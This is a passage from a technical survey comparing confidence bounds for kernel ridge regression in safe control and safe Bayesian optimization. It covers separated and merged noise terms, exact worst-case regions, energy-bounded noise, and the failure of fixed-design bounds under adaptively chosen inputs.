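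Heavy-tailed noise reduces the estimate's average accuracy less than these widths might suggest. In *Regularized least squares learning with heavy-tailed noise is minimax optimal*, Mollenhauer, Muecke and colleagues (2025) assume only that the noise has finitely many finite moments, and prove convergence rates for kernel ridge regression that earlier work had derived only for sub-exponential noise. Their rates are for the excess risk, which is an average over inputs, but a safety constraint has to hold at each input the controller visits.

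*Correlated noise* changes how much repeated readings reduce the noise term. Abbasi-Yadkori's theorem requires each noise value to have mean zero given all earlier ones, so it does not cover a sensor whose error drifts slowly. In the separated bound, the matrix C describes how the errors vary together, and if C is not known exactly, any larger matrix can be used instead. Suppose every pair of errors in the running example has a correlation of 0.2. After a hundred readings at zero, √(hᵀCh) is 0.046, whereas assuming independence would give 0.010, which is almost five times too small. Further repetition can never bring the true value below 0.045, because the shared part of the error does not average out.

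### Region sizes in simulation

To compare whole bands, Teutsch and colleagues integrated the half-width over the domain. They drew up to 1,000 inputs at random from an interval of length 10, or from a square or cube with sides of that length, and repeated this 100 times. They used noise limits of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of a fifth of the limit, and set ϱ equal to the limit. The kernel, B and δ were the same as in the running example. They also adjusted the halfway bound from Fiedler and colleagues (2021), which separates only the noise term, so that it held for all numbers of readings.

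The new bounds gave smaller regions than Abbasi-Yadkori's in all these scenarios. The relative gain grew with the number of dimensions and, in further tests, as the kernel's length scale shrank. Both changes leave more of the domain unexplored, where the merged noise term is most excessive. The grid multiplier also rises with the dimension, from 7.4 to about 9.8 and 11.7 after one reading, but this has a smaller effect. The Bernstein option improved on Hoeffding's only in one dimension with many readings, where the data were dense enough for substantial averaging.

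With few readings, the halfway bound was sometimes better, by up to 7.5 percent of the mean region size. On the interval of length 10, its multiplier stays below the grid multiplier for the first 13 readings. After that, its multiplier is larger because it grows like √t, and its regions quickly get worse.

Two Matérn kernels, which produce rougher functions than the squared-exponential kernel, gave similar results. With a linear kernel, the sub-Gaussian bound did about as well as Abbasi-Yadkori's. A linear function through the origin has only one unknown slope, so the determinant hardly grows. For a noise limit of 0.1 and 1,000 readings, the merged multiplier, including B, is about 10.4 and the grid multiplier about 9.4. Such dense data leave almost no exploration error, so separating it helps little.

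### A doubled determinant in the comparison

The paper's appendix has an extra factor of 2 in Abbasi-Yadkori's multiplier, with 2 ln det(I + K/ϱ²) under the square root instead of the ln det(I + K/ϱ²) in the thesis's theorem. The appendix refers to the formula in the 2024 SafeOpt paper by Fiedler and colleagues, which has the same misprint, so the error probably came from there.

The doubled formula is a valid bound, but wider than the one the thesis proves. The same doubling appears in the appendix's description of the simulations and in the formula for Chowdhury and Gopalan's 2019 bound. If the simulations followed the printed formulas, the plotted regions for both competitors are too large.

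The ranking against Abbasi-Yadkori's bound does not depend on this. For ϱ = σ_M, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

Bσ̃(x) + β_t σ_M‖h(x)‖ ≤ √(B² + β_t²)·σ(x).

After 1,000 readings spread evenly over the interval of length 10, with a noise limit of 0.1, the factor on the right is 10.4. The correct merged multiplier is about 17.4, and the doubled one is about 22.2. Ignoring the discretization term, the new band is at least 40 percent narrower at every input than the merged band with the correct multiplier, and at least 53 percent narrower than the merged band with the doubled one. The doubling error can inflate the merged noise term by at most 41 percent, and it comes closest to this limit in two and three dimensions, where the determinant is largest.

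### The safe-control tests

The control test uses a benchmark from Lahr, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise*. The next state of the system is 0.5x + u − 1 + f(x), where x is the current state, u is the control input and f(x) = exp(−x²)·sin(10x) is unknown to the controller. The next state must be at least 0.05x, and u cannot exceed 2.05 in size. The controller minimizes the squared next state plus u². A state counts as a success if the largest allowed input passes the safety check, which requires

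η(x) ≤ 1.05 + 0.45x + μ(x).

The test used B = 1. Before any data arrive, the estimate is zero and the separated band has a half-width of about 1, so the condition already holds for x above about −0.11, or 53 percent of the test states between −2 and 2. With ϱ = σ_M, the merged band starts at 4.7, which is too wide for the condition to hold at any state. This accounts for much of the early gap between the bounds. The halfway bound's success rate was higher than the new bound's by less than 1.1 percent in the first steps, but the new bound overtook it with more data. After 1,000 readings, the new bound had the largest set of workable states, and its control costs were close to those of a controller that knows f exactly.

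However, B = 1 is too small for this function. f equals 0.976 at x = 0.157 and −0.976 at x = −0.157. The kernel in this test has such a short length scale that its value between those inputs is practically zero, so reaching both values requires a norm of at least 1.38. The norm of f is about 2.4. With a valid B, the separated band would start at 2.4, and no test state would pass before data arrived nearby. All the bounds in the test used the same B, so comparing their noise terms after many readings is still informative. The stated guarantee does not apply to the success rates, and those for small data sets depend heavily on the low value of B.

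A further test used the same system but with chi-squared noise, which is skewed and sub-exponential, with a standard deviation of 0.014. The truncation bounds also used the fact that |f(x)| < 2.

| Bound | Region size as data accumulate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Separated, sub-exponential | Smallest, by more than a factor of 10 | Above zero throughout, 71.6% at the end |
| Separated, with truncation | Stops shrinking | Zero after 50 readings |
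| Separated, variance only | Grows fastest | Zero throughout |
| Merged, with truncation (Chowdhury and Gopalan) | Grows | Zero throughout |

The sub-exponential bound's region was more than 100 times smaller than Chowdhury and Gopalan's, mainly because the bound used more information about the noise. Both truncation bounds used v = 2.01, so their threshold b_t rises from 2.01 after one reading to 11.3 after a thousand, although the noise is usually below 0.02. Separating out the noise term was not enough to help the truncation bound or the variance bound, because their multipliers were too large.

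If we ignore the problem with B, the 71.6 percent figure may understate how well the sub-exponential bound can perform. A centred chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom, scaled to the stated variance, satisfies the noise condition with ν = 0.02 and α = 0.04. The paper lists ν = 0.2, which is valid but ten times larger than necessary. A smaller ν would narrow the band wherever the estimate averages more than a few readings.

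## Exact worst-case bounds that treat function and noise jointly

A separated bound adds the largest possible exploration error to a limit on the noise-induced error. Once the readings are known, this sum can overstate the worst-case error. Each reading fixes the total f(x_i) + M_i, so a higher function value at x_i requires a lower noise value there. The noise values required by the largest exploration error may therefore differ from those that shift the estimate most, in which case the two worst cases cannot occur together.

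If the noise never exceeds a limit σ_v in magnitude, f could be any function that has norm at most B and lies within σ_v of every reading. The values these functions take at x form the *exact region* at x, and a band that is certain to contain f must cover all of it.

### What adding two maxima costs

Maddalena, Scharnhorst and Jones (2020), in *Deterministic error bounds for kernel-based learning techniques under bounded noise*, derived a separated bound that holds with certainty. It starts from the function that passes through all the readings, which is the estimate for ϱ = 0 and has weights w(x) = K⁻¹k(x). The half-width around it is

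σ₀(x)·√(B² − m²) + σ_v·Σ|w_i(x)|,

where σ₀(x) is the posterior standard deviation for ϱ = 0 and m is the smallest norm of any function within σ_v of all the readings. (A band around the ridge estimate needs a further term for the distance between the two estimates.)

Suppose the running example has σ_v = 0.1 and a single reading of 4.9 at zero, so f(0) lies between 4.8 and 5.0. At distance 0.5 the kernel value is 0.779 and σ₀ is 0.627. The exploration term reaches its maximum of 0.878 when f(0) = 4.8, because this leaves the most norm for variation elsewhere. The noise term is 0.078. Adding both to the estimate of 3.816 puts the upper edge at 4.772. But the noise raises the upper edge only if f(0) is above 4.9, and it adds the full 0.078 only at f(0) = 5.0, where no norm is left and the exploration error is zero. The highest value f(0.5) can take is 4.616. At the lower edge, f(0) = 4.8 is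 the worst case for both terms, so the sum gives the correct value of 2.860. The separated half-width is 0.956 and the exact one is 0.878, so adding the maxima makes the band 9 percent too wide.

This loss is small compared with the benefit of using the reading's value. The limit Bσ̃(x), which does not depend on the outputs, gives a half-width of 3.21 at the same input. If the reading is 0 instead of 4.9, the separated and exact half-widths differ by less than 0.001.

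At the measured input, the exact half-width is 0.1 for any reading between −4.9 and 4.9. The separated bound Bσ̃ + 0.1|h| falls from 0.149 for ϱ = 0.1 to 0.102 for ϱ = 0.02. It approaches 0.1 as ϱ goes to zero and the smoothing bias disappears.

However, a very small ϱ can widen the separated band when readings lie close together. For example, with readings of 0 at inputs 0 and 0.02, the weights at input 1 for ϱ = 0 are −18.4 and 18.8. The noise term is then 3.72, compared with 0.04 for the first reading alone, so adding the second reading increases the separated half-width from 4.69 to 7.53. A noise term of 3.72 would require f to change from −0.1 to 0.1 over a distance of 0.02. Such a function has a norm of at least 7.07, which B = 5 rules out. With both readings, the exact half-width falls slightly, from 4.69 to 4.66, and the separated bound with ϱ = 0.1 gives 4.72.

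Maddalena and colleagues observed this effect in their simulations. When they raised the number of readings from 20 to 100, the average width of their bands fell from 1.20 to 0.73 for one estimation method and from 1.35 to 0.74 for the other, but both bands widened near the ends of the domain. The merged bound from Hashimoto and colleagues fell from 2.14 to 1.41. In a two-dimensional test with 625 readings, the average error bound was 2.10 for inputs on a regular grid and 3.60 for random inputs. They ended by asking whether one could bound the values of f without centring the band on a particular estimate.

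### The exact region as a convex program

Scharnhorst, Maddalena and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, answered that question by computing the exact region. The difficulty is that the search runs over infinitely many functions. Any candidate f is a weighted sum of the kernel's bumps at the measured inputs and at x, plus a remainder orthogonal to all of these bumps. By the reproducing property, the remainder is zero at all those inputs, so it uses up norm without changing anything that matters. Dropping it leaves only the values c₁, …, c_t at the measured inputs and the value c_x at x. The upper edge of the region is the largest c_x for which

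cᵀK₊⁻¹c ≤ B² and |c_i − y_i| ≤ σ_v for every reading,

where c collects all t + 1 values and K₊ is the kernel matrix for the measured inputs together with x. Minimizing c_x gives the lower edge. Both problems are convex, so standard solvers find the global optimum.

Unlike the closed-form bands, this region can never widen with new data. Its full width at a measured input is at most 2σ_v, and at most σ_v if a reading there falls outside the region. If two readings at the same input have noise of exactly σ_v and −σ_v, the region there shrinks to a single point.

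Scharnhorst and colleagues also show where the earlier bound loses precision. One obtains it from the exact problem by letting the noise take two different values at once, one in the norm limit and another in the weighted sum. But their *dual* problem, which approaches the same maximum from above, leads to a more favourable view of separation. For any weights w,

f(x) ≤ wᵀy + B‖r‖ + σ_v·Σ|w_i|, with r = k(·,x) − Σ w_i k(·,x_i).

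This bound separates the two errors. B‖r‖ limits the exploration error for these weights, and the last term limits the noise-induced error. Eliminating the dual problem's single scalar variable leaves a search for the weights that minimize the right-hand side. Scharnhorst and colleagues prove that this minimum equals the exact upper edge, provided B and σ_v strictly exceed the true norm and the true noise.

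Separating the errors need not widen the bounds if the weights can depend on the outputs and differ between the two edges. The usual bounds are wider than necessary because they use one set of ridge weights for both edges. With a reading of 4.9 at zero, the ridge weight at distance 0.5 is 0.77, while the best weights are −1.37 for the upper edge and 2.93 for the lower. The upper weight is negative because of the norm limit. When f(0) is already close to 5, a higher reading at zero lowers the highest value the function can take nearby.

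The largest comparison used 100 readings of a function of two variables with B = 1,200. The table gives average full widths.

| Inputs | Noise limit | Exact | Separated | Merged, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular grid | 1 | 6.21 | 11.07 | 605 |
| Random | 1 | 14.62 | 64.78 | 643 |
| Regular grid | 5 | 20.29 | 49.15 | 1,090 |
| Random | 5 | 39.95 | 312.44 | 1,117 |

The separated bound is about twice as wide as the exact region for inputs on the grid and four to eight times as wide for random inputs. Some of this excess comes from the problem with closely spaced readings, because the separated bound uses ϱ = 0.

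The widths in the last column don't isolate the effect of merging, because they also depend on ϱ. The merged formula used the noise's standard deviation as ϱ (0.39 at the lower noise level), although the function's norm could be as large as 1,200. After one reading, Abbasi-Yadkori's bound has a full width of 870 at the measured input with ϱ = 0.39, but 6 with ϱ = 0.001.

Whether a controller passes a safety check can depend on whether the exact or the separated bound is used. Scharnhorst and colleagues simulated a chemical reactor under a controller that did not account for uncertainty, and used data from 800 starting points to bound the two concentrations up to eight steps ahead. The boxes containing the possible concentrations had an average area of 0.178 with the separated bound and 0.074 with the exact one. For one trajectory, the separated box extended below the permitted minimum of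 one concentration, so the control actions failed the check. The same actions passed with the exact bound because its box stayed within the limits.

### A posterior-variance formula that is exact

The exact region seems to have little in common with the merged band μ(x) ± βσ(x). Lahr and colleagues showed in 2025 that, under a slightly different assumption about the noise, it takes exactly that form. They limit the noise's *energy*, the sum of its squares:

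Σ M_i² ≤ W².

If no single noise value exceeds σ_v in magnitude, the sum of the squared noise values over t readings is at most W² = tσ_v². The converse holds only for a single reading, because with more readings this energy limit also allows one noise value of σ_v√t if all the others are zero. A more general version replaces the sum of squares with a quadratic form that describes correlated noise. Neither version requires the noise to be independent or to follow a particular distribution.

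The proof first replaces the separate limits on the function and the noise with a single, looser one:

‖f‖² + Σ M_i²/ϱ² ≤ B² + W²/ϱ².

Here ϱ is a free parameter that sets how much a unit of noise counts against a unit of function norm. Among all pairs of function and noise that reproduce the readings, the ridge estimate μ and its residuals make the left-hand side smallest, and this smallest value is yᵀ(K + ϱ²I)⁻¹y. The difference g = f − μ can use only what remains,

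β² = B² + W²/ϱ² − yᵀ(K + ϱ²I)⁻¹y.

The readings are fixed, so changing the function by g(x_i) at a measured input changes the noise there by −g(x_i). The squared size of the change is therefore ‖g‖² + Σ g(x_i)²/ϱ². This is the second norm from Abbasi-Yadkori's proof, so the same step as there gives

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x),

and some function attains this limit. A single multiplier of σ(x) is thus the natural result of treating function and noise together. With W² = tσ_v² and ϱ = σ_v, it is the merged bound from Hashimoto and colleagues.

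Any conservatism comes from combining the two limits, and Lahr and colleagues prove that it disappears for the best choice of ϱ. The exact upper edge is the smallest value of μ(x) + βσ(x) over all ϱ > 0, and the exact lower edge is the largest value of μ(x) − βσ(x). The proof gives each original limit a *Lagrange multiplier*, which measures how much the maximum of f(x) would rise if that limit were relaxed slightly. When both limits matter, the best ϱ² is the norm limit's multiplier divided by the noise limit's. With this ratio, the combined limit has the same worst case as the two separate ones.

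The running example with a reading of 0 and W = 0.1 shows how strongly the half-width depends on ϱ.

| ϱ | At the measured input | At distance 0.5 | At distance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.112 | 7.01 | 11.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.507 | 3.22 | 5.10 |
| 1 | 3.54 | 4.17 | 5.00 |
| Best for each input | 0.100 (ϱ → 0) | 3.21 (ϱ = 0.13) | 5.00 (ϱ → ∞) |

At the measured input, only the noise limit matters, and the best ϱ tends to zero. At distance 2, only the norm limit matters. The function 5k(·,2) reaches 5 there and has the value 0.092 at zero, which is compatible with a reading of 0, so the reading does not lower the largest possible value. At distance 0.5, both limits matter. No single ϱ suits all three inputs, so a merged band with a fixed ϱ is too wide at some input. But the form μ ± βσ alone does not show whether a band is conservative.

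The result generalizes two classical bounds, Golomb and Weinberger's 1959 bound for noise-free interpolation and Fogel's 1979 bound for linear regression with energy-bounded noise.

The calculation needs only a search over one number per edge, and every ϱ gives a valid bound, so the search can stop early. Lahr and colleagues say that the program from Scharnhorst and colleagues, by contrast, gives a valid bound only when solved to optimality. That is true of the original program, but any choice of weights in its dual gives a valid bound.

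Their experiment used random functions of norm 1 on the interval from 0 to 4, the running example's kernel, and noise of at most 0.01. They took between 1 and 1,000 readings, set W² = t·0.01², and averaged the area of the region over 1,000 runs. With few readings, the exact region and the band with fixed ϱ = 0.01 were both much smaller than Abbasi-Yadkori's 99 percent band. This is because, with ϱ = 0.01 in both formulas, the multiplier for energy-bounded noise is at most 1.41 after one reading, while Abbasi-Yadkori's is 5.29.

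With many readings the order reversed, because the deterministic regions stopped shrinking while Abbasi-Yadkori's band continued to narrow. The allowed energy grows with every reading, so the deterministic multiplier grows roughly like √t and cancels the decline in σ(x).

### Several outputs and the quadrotor example

*Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to functions with several outputs and to noise that satisfies several quadratic limits at once. Each limit has its own parameter ϱ_j, and minimizing μ + βσ over all these parameters gives the exact upper edge. If there is one limit per reading, this is the exact region from Scharnhorst and colleagues. That region therefore has both a merged and a separated formula, and each is exact when its parameters are optimal. Wherever the merged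 formula's gradient is zero, its value is the global minimum.

The paper tests the bound on a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor. The unknown function gives the vehicle's horizontal and vertical acceleration, measured relative to its body, as a function of the tilt angle. Wind disturbs the measurements by up to 4.0 parallel to the ground but only 0.5 vertically, and the noise limit is an ellipse with these half-axes. The older methods handle one output at a time and need a single noise limit for every direction, which had to be 4.0. In the table, an excess of 0 means that a method's region matches the exact region for the ellipse, and 1 means that it is no improvement on the region the norm bound implies before any data.

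| Method | Noise limit | Mean excess, 100 measurements | Mean time | Mean excess, 1,000 measurements | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, general solver | Ellipse | 0 | 0.66 s | 0 | 303 s |
| Exact, general solver | Uniform | 0.22 | 0.19 s | 0.19 | 34 s |
| Scharnhorst and colleagues | Uniform | 0.22 | 0.02 s | 0.19 | 2.7 s |
| Merged formula, 100 gradient steps | Ellipse | 0.00 | 1.5 s | 0.15 | 5.1 s |
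| Merged formula, 100 gradient steps | Uniform | 0.23 | 0.76 s | 0.37 | 1.1 s |
| Separated (Reed and colleagues) | Uniform | 0.70 | 0.01 s | 0.71 | 0.05 s |

With 1,000 measurements, the gradient steps did not reach the optimum. More than 95 percent of the best parameters were infinite, so most of the noise limits did not affect the worst case.

Lahr and colleagues attribute the conservatism of the separated bound to the separation itself, but the table does not isolate that effect. About 0.2 of the excess comes from replacing the ellipse with a uniform limit. Much of the rest probably comes from the exploration term, which uses σ(x) where σ̃(x) would be enough. With the published settings and a single reading of 0, the separated half-width at the measured input is 7.16 and the exact one is 4. Using σ̃ reduces the separated half-width to 4.83, which removes about three quarters of the excess.

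### What a worst-case noise set leaves out

Teutsch and colleagues object that deterministic bounds tend to be overly conservative. The exact region is as narrow as its assumptions allow, so the objection can only apply to those assumptions. Unlike a probabilistic separated bound, the exact region does not assume independent errors, so it cannot rely on them averaging out.

How much this matters depends on how often the noise comes near its limit. Suppose the running example has 100 readings at input zero, with independent noise that never exceeds 0.1. The table compares typical half-widths there for two noise distributions. The probabilistic bound is the separated pointwise bound with δ = 0.001 and the actual noise variance as the variance proxy.

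| Noise | Exact, limit on each reading | Exact, limit on energy | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between −0.1 and 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.023 |
| Bell-shaped, standard deviation 0.02 | 0.050 | 0.098 | 0.008 |

When the noise in each reading is within ±0.1, f(0) must lie within 0.1 of both the highest and lowest readings, so those two readings determine the exact region. Uniform noise often comes close to its limits, so the region shrinks in proportion to 1/N, faster than the 1/√N that averaging achieves. With bell-shaped noise, readings that extreme are rare, and averaging works much better. A loose limit also widens the exact region. If the engineer assumes 0.12 for the uniform noise instead of 0.1, the half-width is 0.022, and more readings cannot bring it below 0.02.

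The energy limit does worst in both rows because it allows a common shift of nearly 0.1 in all the noise values. This is why the regions in the 2025 experiment stopped shrinking.

In practice, a constant sensor offset shifts all readings by the same amount. If every reading is 0.05 too high and the total noise stays within 0.1, both exact regions still contain f(0). A probabilistic band of half-width 0.008 around the average misses f(0), and more readings narrow the band around the wrong value. Lahr and colleagues warned in 2025 that shrinking intervals can mislead this way when the noise is not both independent and zero-mean.

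An engineer who trusts both the noise limit and the independence assumption can intersect the exact region with a probabilistic band. The intersection is at least as narrow as either one, and it keeps the band's probability of 1 − δ because the exact region always contains the true function under these assumptions.

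## When earlier noise decides where the next measurement is taken

The exact worst-case bounds cover every noise vector within the limit, so they hold for any way of choosing the inputs. The probabilistic separated bounds rely on errors averaging out, and their proofs assume that the noise cannot influence the weights h(x). In safe optimization the noise does influence the weights, because earlier readings help decide later inputs.

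Vakili, Scarlett and Javidi (2021) define two kinds of design in *Open Problem*. In a *fixed* design, every input is independent of all the noise, while in an *adaptive* design, the learner picks each input after seeing the earlier readings. Abbasi-Yadkori's bound covers both, but the probabilistic separated bounds discussed so far cover only fixed designs.

### How the choice of inputs biases an estimate

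Suppose f(0) = 0 and someone measures f at 0, hoping for a high value. If the first reading is positive, they stop. Otherwise they take a second reading and use both. With the running example's settings and Gaussian noise, the first noise value gets a weight of 0.990 when it is positive and 0.498 when it is negative. The noise-induced error therefore averages 0.020, although each noise value has mean zero. Someone who keeps measuring until the average rises above a band with a fixed multiplier, such as 3.90, is certain to succeed eventually, though it may take an enormous number of readings.

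The grid bound from Teutsch and colleagues still holds when the input is fixed and only the number of readings depends on the noise, because the bound covers every number of readings at once. Using several unrelated inputs increases the multiplier only slightly. Readings at one such input carry no information about the others, so the error at each input depends only on how many readings it received. For ten such inputs and up to 100 readings, applying Boole's inequality over these counts gives a multiplier of 5.4, compared with as much as 9.1 from the determinant in Abbasi-Yadkori's bound.

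The damage is much greater when readings at different inputs depend on the same unknown quantity. Let the input consist of an operating point b and a correction a between −1 and 1, with kernel aa′ + exp(−(b−b′)²). Suppose f is zero everywhere, so every reading is pure noise. At each of 1,000 operating points, spaced four units apart, an engineer measures once with a = 0, then sets a to minus that reading and measures again. After a high first reading, a is negative and the second reading tends to be lower than the first, only because the first was unusually high. Kernel regression fits this drop as an effect of a and gives a slope of about 0.99, although the true slope is zero.

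The engineer also takes 1,000 readings with a = 0 at one further operating point. The estimate at that point with a = 1 is then about 0.99, with a posterior standard deviation of only 0.045. The table gives typical half-widths there for B = 5 and δ = 0.001.

| Band | Half-width | Contains the true value, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Separated, pointwise (Molodchyk and colleagues) | 0.19 | No |
| Separated, grid (Teutsch and colleagues) | 0.6 | No |
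| Unmerged | 3.3 | Yes |
| Merged (Abbasi-Yadkori) | 3.5 | Yes |

### Why the proofs do not carry over

The difference is when each coefficient becomes known. In the proof of Abbasi-Yadkori's bound, the noise value M_i is multiplied by g(x_i), which the learner fixes before M_i occurs. In the sum Mᵀh(x), M_i is multiplied by h_i(x), which depends on all t inputs, including those the learner picks after M_i has affected a reading.

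Teutsch and colleagues say in a footnote that they treat the inputs as deterministic, unlike Abbasi-Yadkori or Chowdhury and Gopalan. They also prove a corollary for noise that is sub-Gaussian given all earlier noise, which resembles the condition in Abbasi-Yadkori's theorem. The corollary allows more kinds of noise but not adaptive inputs, because the weights multiplying the noise in its proof are still fixed. They nevertheless recommend uniform bounds for safe Bayesian optimization, and suggest a smaller grid when a rule selects each new input. Their theorem covers such a rule only if its choices don't depend on the outputs.

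A grid over all possible input sequences would give valid but wide confidence regions. With m candidate inputs, there are mᵗ possible sequences after t readings, so the multiplier grows like √t. For ten inputs and 100 readings, the multiplier is 21.8.

### The open problem

For fixed designs, the merged pointwise bound from Vakili and colleagues has a multiplier that stays constant as readings accumulate. If f does not change too fast, a grid makes the bound uniform, and the noise part of the multiplier grows only like √(d ln n) for n readings in d dimensions. For adaptive designs, the best known noise part grows like √γ, where γ is the maximum information gain. The open-problem paper asked for the slowest possible growth in the adaptive case and conjectured that a factor depending on d and the logarithm of n could replace √γ.

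Much of the theory of bandit algorithms depended on the answer. For the rule that always picks the point with the highest upper edge, the standard analysis gives a total regret bound of roughly γ√n. For the Matérn kernel with smoothness ν in d dimensions, γ grows roughly like n^(d/(2ν+d)). In three dimensions with ν = 1, the regret bound grows like n^1.1, which is worse than the trivial bound proportional to n.

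*A Lower Bound for Linear and Kernel Regression with Adaptive Covariates* (Lattimore, 2023) answered the question for a model in which readings arrive continuously. The unknown is a vector of d + 1 coefficients. With probability ½ they are all zero, and otherwise the first is 1 and the rest are random. The experimenter fixes d coordinates of the input in advance and uses the remaining one to cancel the response predicted by the current estimate of the random coefficients. The readings then contain no information about whether the first coefficient is 0 or 1. The best estimate is ½, which is always wrong by ½, while the regression's reported variance keeps shrinking.

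Lattimore computes the resulting error exactly. If the fixed coordinates take turns equally and the ridge parameter is 1, the smallest possible mean squared error, in units of the reported variance, is

( 1 + d ln(1 + n/d) − d + d²/(d + n) ) / 4.

For d = 10 and n = 1,000, the typical error is 3.1 reported standard deviations, and for d = 100 and n = 10,000 it is 9.5. In a fixed design, the error would stay bounded. This result holds for every estimator, not just ridge regression. It also contradicts two earlier confidence bounds, one co-written by Lattimore. Both proofs had errors in their covering arguments, a general technique that the grid bound also uses.

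For kernels, however, the result covered only continuous time, with only simulations to support the discrete case. Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*, also point out that the domain in Lattimore's kernel construction grows with n, and that the error concerns a quantity that is not the function's value at any input.

### What the 2026 lower bound proves

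Hu and Simchi-Levi closed these gaps in November 2026. Their inputs (a, b) lie in a fixed rectangle, and their kernel adds a linear kernel in a to a periodic kernel in b whose smoothness is a number s above ½. The function is −Ba and the noise is Gaussian. The experimenter passes 20 times over n/20 evenly spaced values of b, and sets a each time to a small negative multiple of a weighted sum of earlier noise values. For all sufficiently large n, with probability at least 6/11,

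|f(x₀) − μ(x₀)| ≥ c·( B + (σ_M/ϱ)·√γ )·σ(x₀)

at the input x₀ = (1, 0), which they fix before any data arrive. The constant c depends only on s, and √γ grows like n^(1/(4s)). For s = 1, the required multiplier doubles when n increases sixteenfold. Together with the known upper bound, this settles how the multiplier must grow for this kernel, up to constant factors. The hoped-for logarithmic growth is impossible for kernels in general.

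The construction works because later readings change the weights of earlier ones. In a fixed design, the noise sum that shifts the estimate of the linear part has mean zero. Here its mean, in units of σ_M and before values of a outside the rectangle are cut off, is √E, where

E = Σ ( 1/(ϱ² + v_i) − 1/(ϱ² + u_i) ).

In this formula, u_i is the posterior variance of the periodic part at the i-th value of b given only the earlier readings, and v_i is the same variance given all the other readings. If later readings added no information, E would be zero.

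The lower bound also applies to separated bands. When ϱ = σ_M, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that Bσ̃(x) + cσ_M‖h(x)‖ is at most √(B² + c²)·σ(x) for any multiplier c. A separated band whose multiplier is constant or grows logarithmically must therefore fail on this design once n is large.

The proof needs the linear component, and Hu and Simchi-Levi leave open whether a Matérn or squared-exponential kernel alone has the same problem. There is less to gain for the squared-exponential kernel in the running example, since √γ grows no faster than (ln n)^((d+1)/2). The result covers intervals centred on the ridge estimate, and other estimators or kinds of interval might do better. Even a multiplier computed from the data cannot avoid the problem on this design. However, the reported standard deviation at x₀ does not shrink there, so the estimate eventually leaves the range that B allows,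 which a user would notice by checking that range.

The experimenter in the proof also knows f and uses it to recover the noise from each reading. A safe optimizer doesn't have access to f and isn't designed to recover the noise. No one has shown that its ordinary choices come close to the worst case, or proved that the smaller multiplier is valid for them.

### What can still be separated

The limit Bσ̃(x) on the exploration term still holds, because its proof involves no probability and applies to any inputs the learner ends up with. This is why the unmerged band remains valid for adaptive designs.

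The noise term can also keep its separate form. The halfway bound from Fiedler and colleagues assumes fixed inputs, but its proof only limits the length of the noise vector M. If each noise value is independent of everything before it, that length has the same distribution however the learner picks the inputs. Combining the halfway bound's noise term with Bσ̃(x) therefore gives a fully separated band that is valid for adaptive inputs, though only for one number of readings at a time. In the correction example, its half-width is 2.6, compared with 3.3 for the unmerged band. On a short interval with dense readings, the unmerged band is narrower because the halfway multiplier grows faster.

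### Remedies and their costs

One way to keep the small multiplier is to choose inputs by posterior variance alone. Vakili and colleagues analysed an algorithm that always measures where σ(x) is largest. Since σ(x) does not depend on the outputs, all the inputs could be listed before the first reading. After n readings, the best input found falls short of the true maximum by at most about √(γ/n), compared with γ/√n in earlier analyses of other algorithms. But the algorithm keeps measuring inputs that earlier readings have shown to be poor. The method also does not carry over directly to safe optimization, because the readings determine which inputs pass the safety check, so even choosing the most uncertain of those inputs depends on earlier readings.

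Choosing inputs in batches avoids this problem. The learner fixes the certified set, chooses a whole batch of inputs by posterior variance, and updates the set only when the batch is complete. According to the open-problem paper, Li and Scarlett observed that fixed-design bounds then hold within each batch, provided the regression uses only that batch's data, though earlier data may guide the choice of inputs. One can still intersect the bands from different batches if δ is divided among them.

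Whether this helps depends on where the readings are. The table compares two bands that both hold uniformly over the inputs. One uses four batches of 25 readings and applies the grid bound with δ/4 to each batch. The other is the unmerged band for all 100 readings.

| 100 readings | Four batches, grid bound | Unmerged band, all data |
|---|---|---|
| All at zero: half-width at zero | 0.15 | 0.048 |
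| Far apart: half-width at a measured input | 0.84 | 2.22 |

If the learner cannot pool readings, repeated readings at the same input become much less useful, while readings at scattered inputs lose little value. The scattered readings are also the ones that make the determinant large.

A third remedy splits each reading in two. If the noise is exactly Gaussian with known standard deviation σ_M, one can draw an artificial noise value ξ from the same distribution and turn the reading y into two copies, y + ξ and y − ξ. The copies' errors are independent, so one copy can be used to choose the inputs and the other to compute the estimate. Each copy's noise has a standard deviation 1.41 times as large, which widens the pointwise band at the running example's measured input from 0.436 to about 0.60. If the value used for σ_M is wrong, the errors are correlated. In safe optimization, if the safety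 check uses the copy reserved for the estimate, that copy's noise again influences the next input. The 2026 work on data thinning mentioned earlier splits readings for unconstrained optimization, and Hu and Simchi-Levi note that its method proceeds in phases that eliminate inputs.

The open-problem paper describes another approach, published by Janz and colleagues in 2020. They divided the domain into many parts and fitted a separate regression to each. This improves the adaptive bound because each band depends only on local readings, but readings in one part no longer help estimate the function in the next.

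The simplest remedy is to keep the larger multiplier. For the running example's kernel on an interval of length 10, it is only about a third larger than the grid multiplier after a thousand readings. For tuning one or two parameters with a smooth kernel, keeping it is probably better than discarding data. Batches become more attractive with rough kernels or many dimensions.

### Which published comparisons are like for like

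In the region-size simulations, Teutsch and colleagues drew the inputs uniformly at random, independently of the noise. Their bound and Abbasi-Yadkori's are both valid in this setting and hold for all inputs and all numbers of readings. The comparison is fair for someone with a fixed design, but it does not measure the benefit of separation alone, because part of the width of Abbasi-Yadkori's bound allows for adaptive inputs, which the simulations never used. Teutsch and colleagues do not state how they chose the training inputs for their safe-control test.

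In the safe optimization test by Molodchyk and colleagues, the algorithm chose inputs adaptively. Abbasi-Yadkori's theorem covers that setting, but the theorem for the new band does not, so the new band achieved its lower regret without a proven guarantee. This matters less at the start of each run, when the algorithm only repeats the known safe input and noise can affect only how long it does so. At this stage, the new band needs seven fewer readings than the merged band, and the unmerged band needs six fewer without relying on the stronger assumption.

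## When the function's complexity or the noise level is not known

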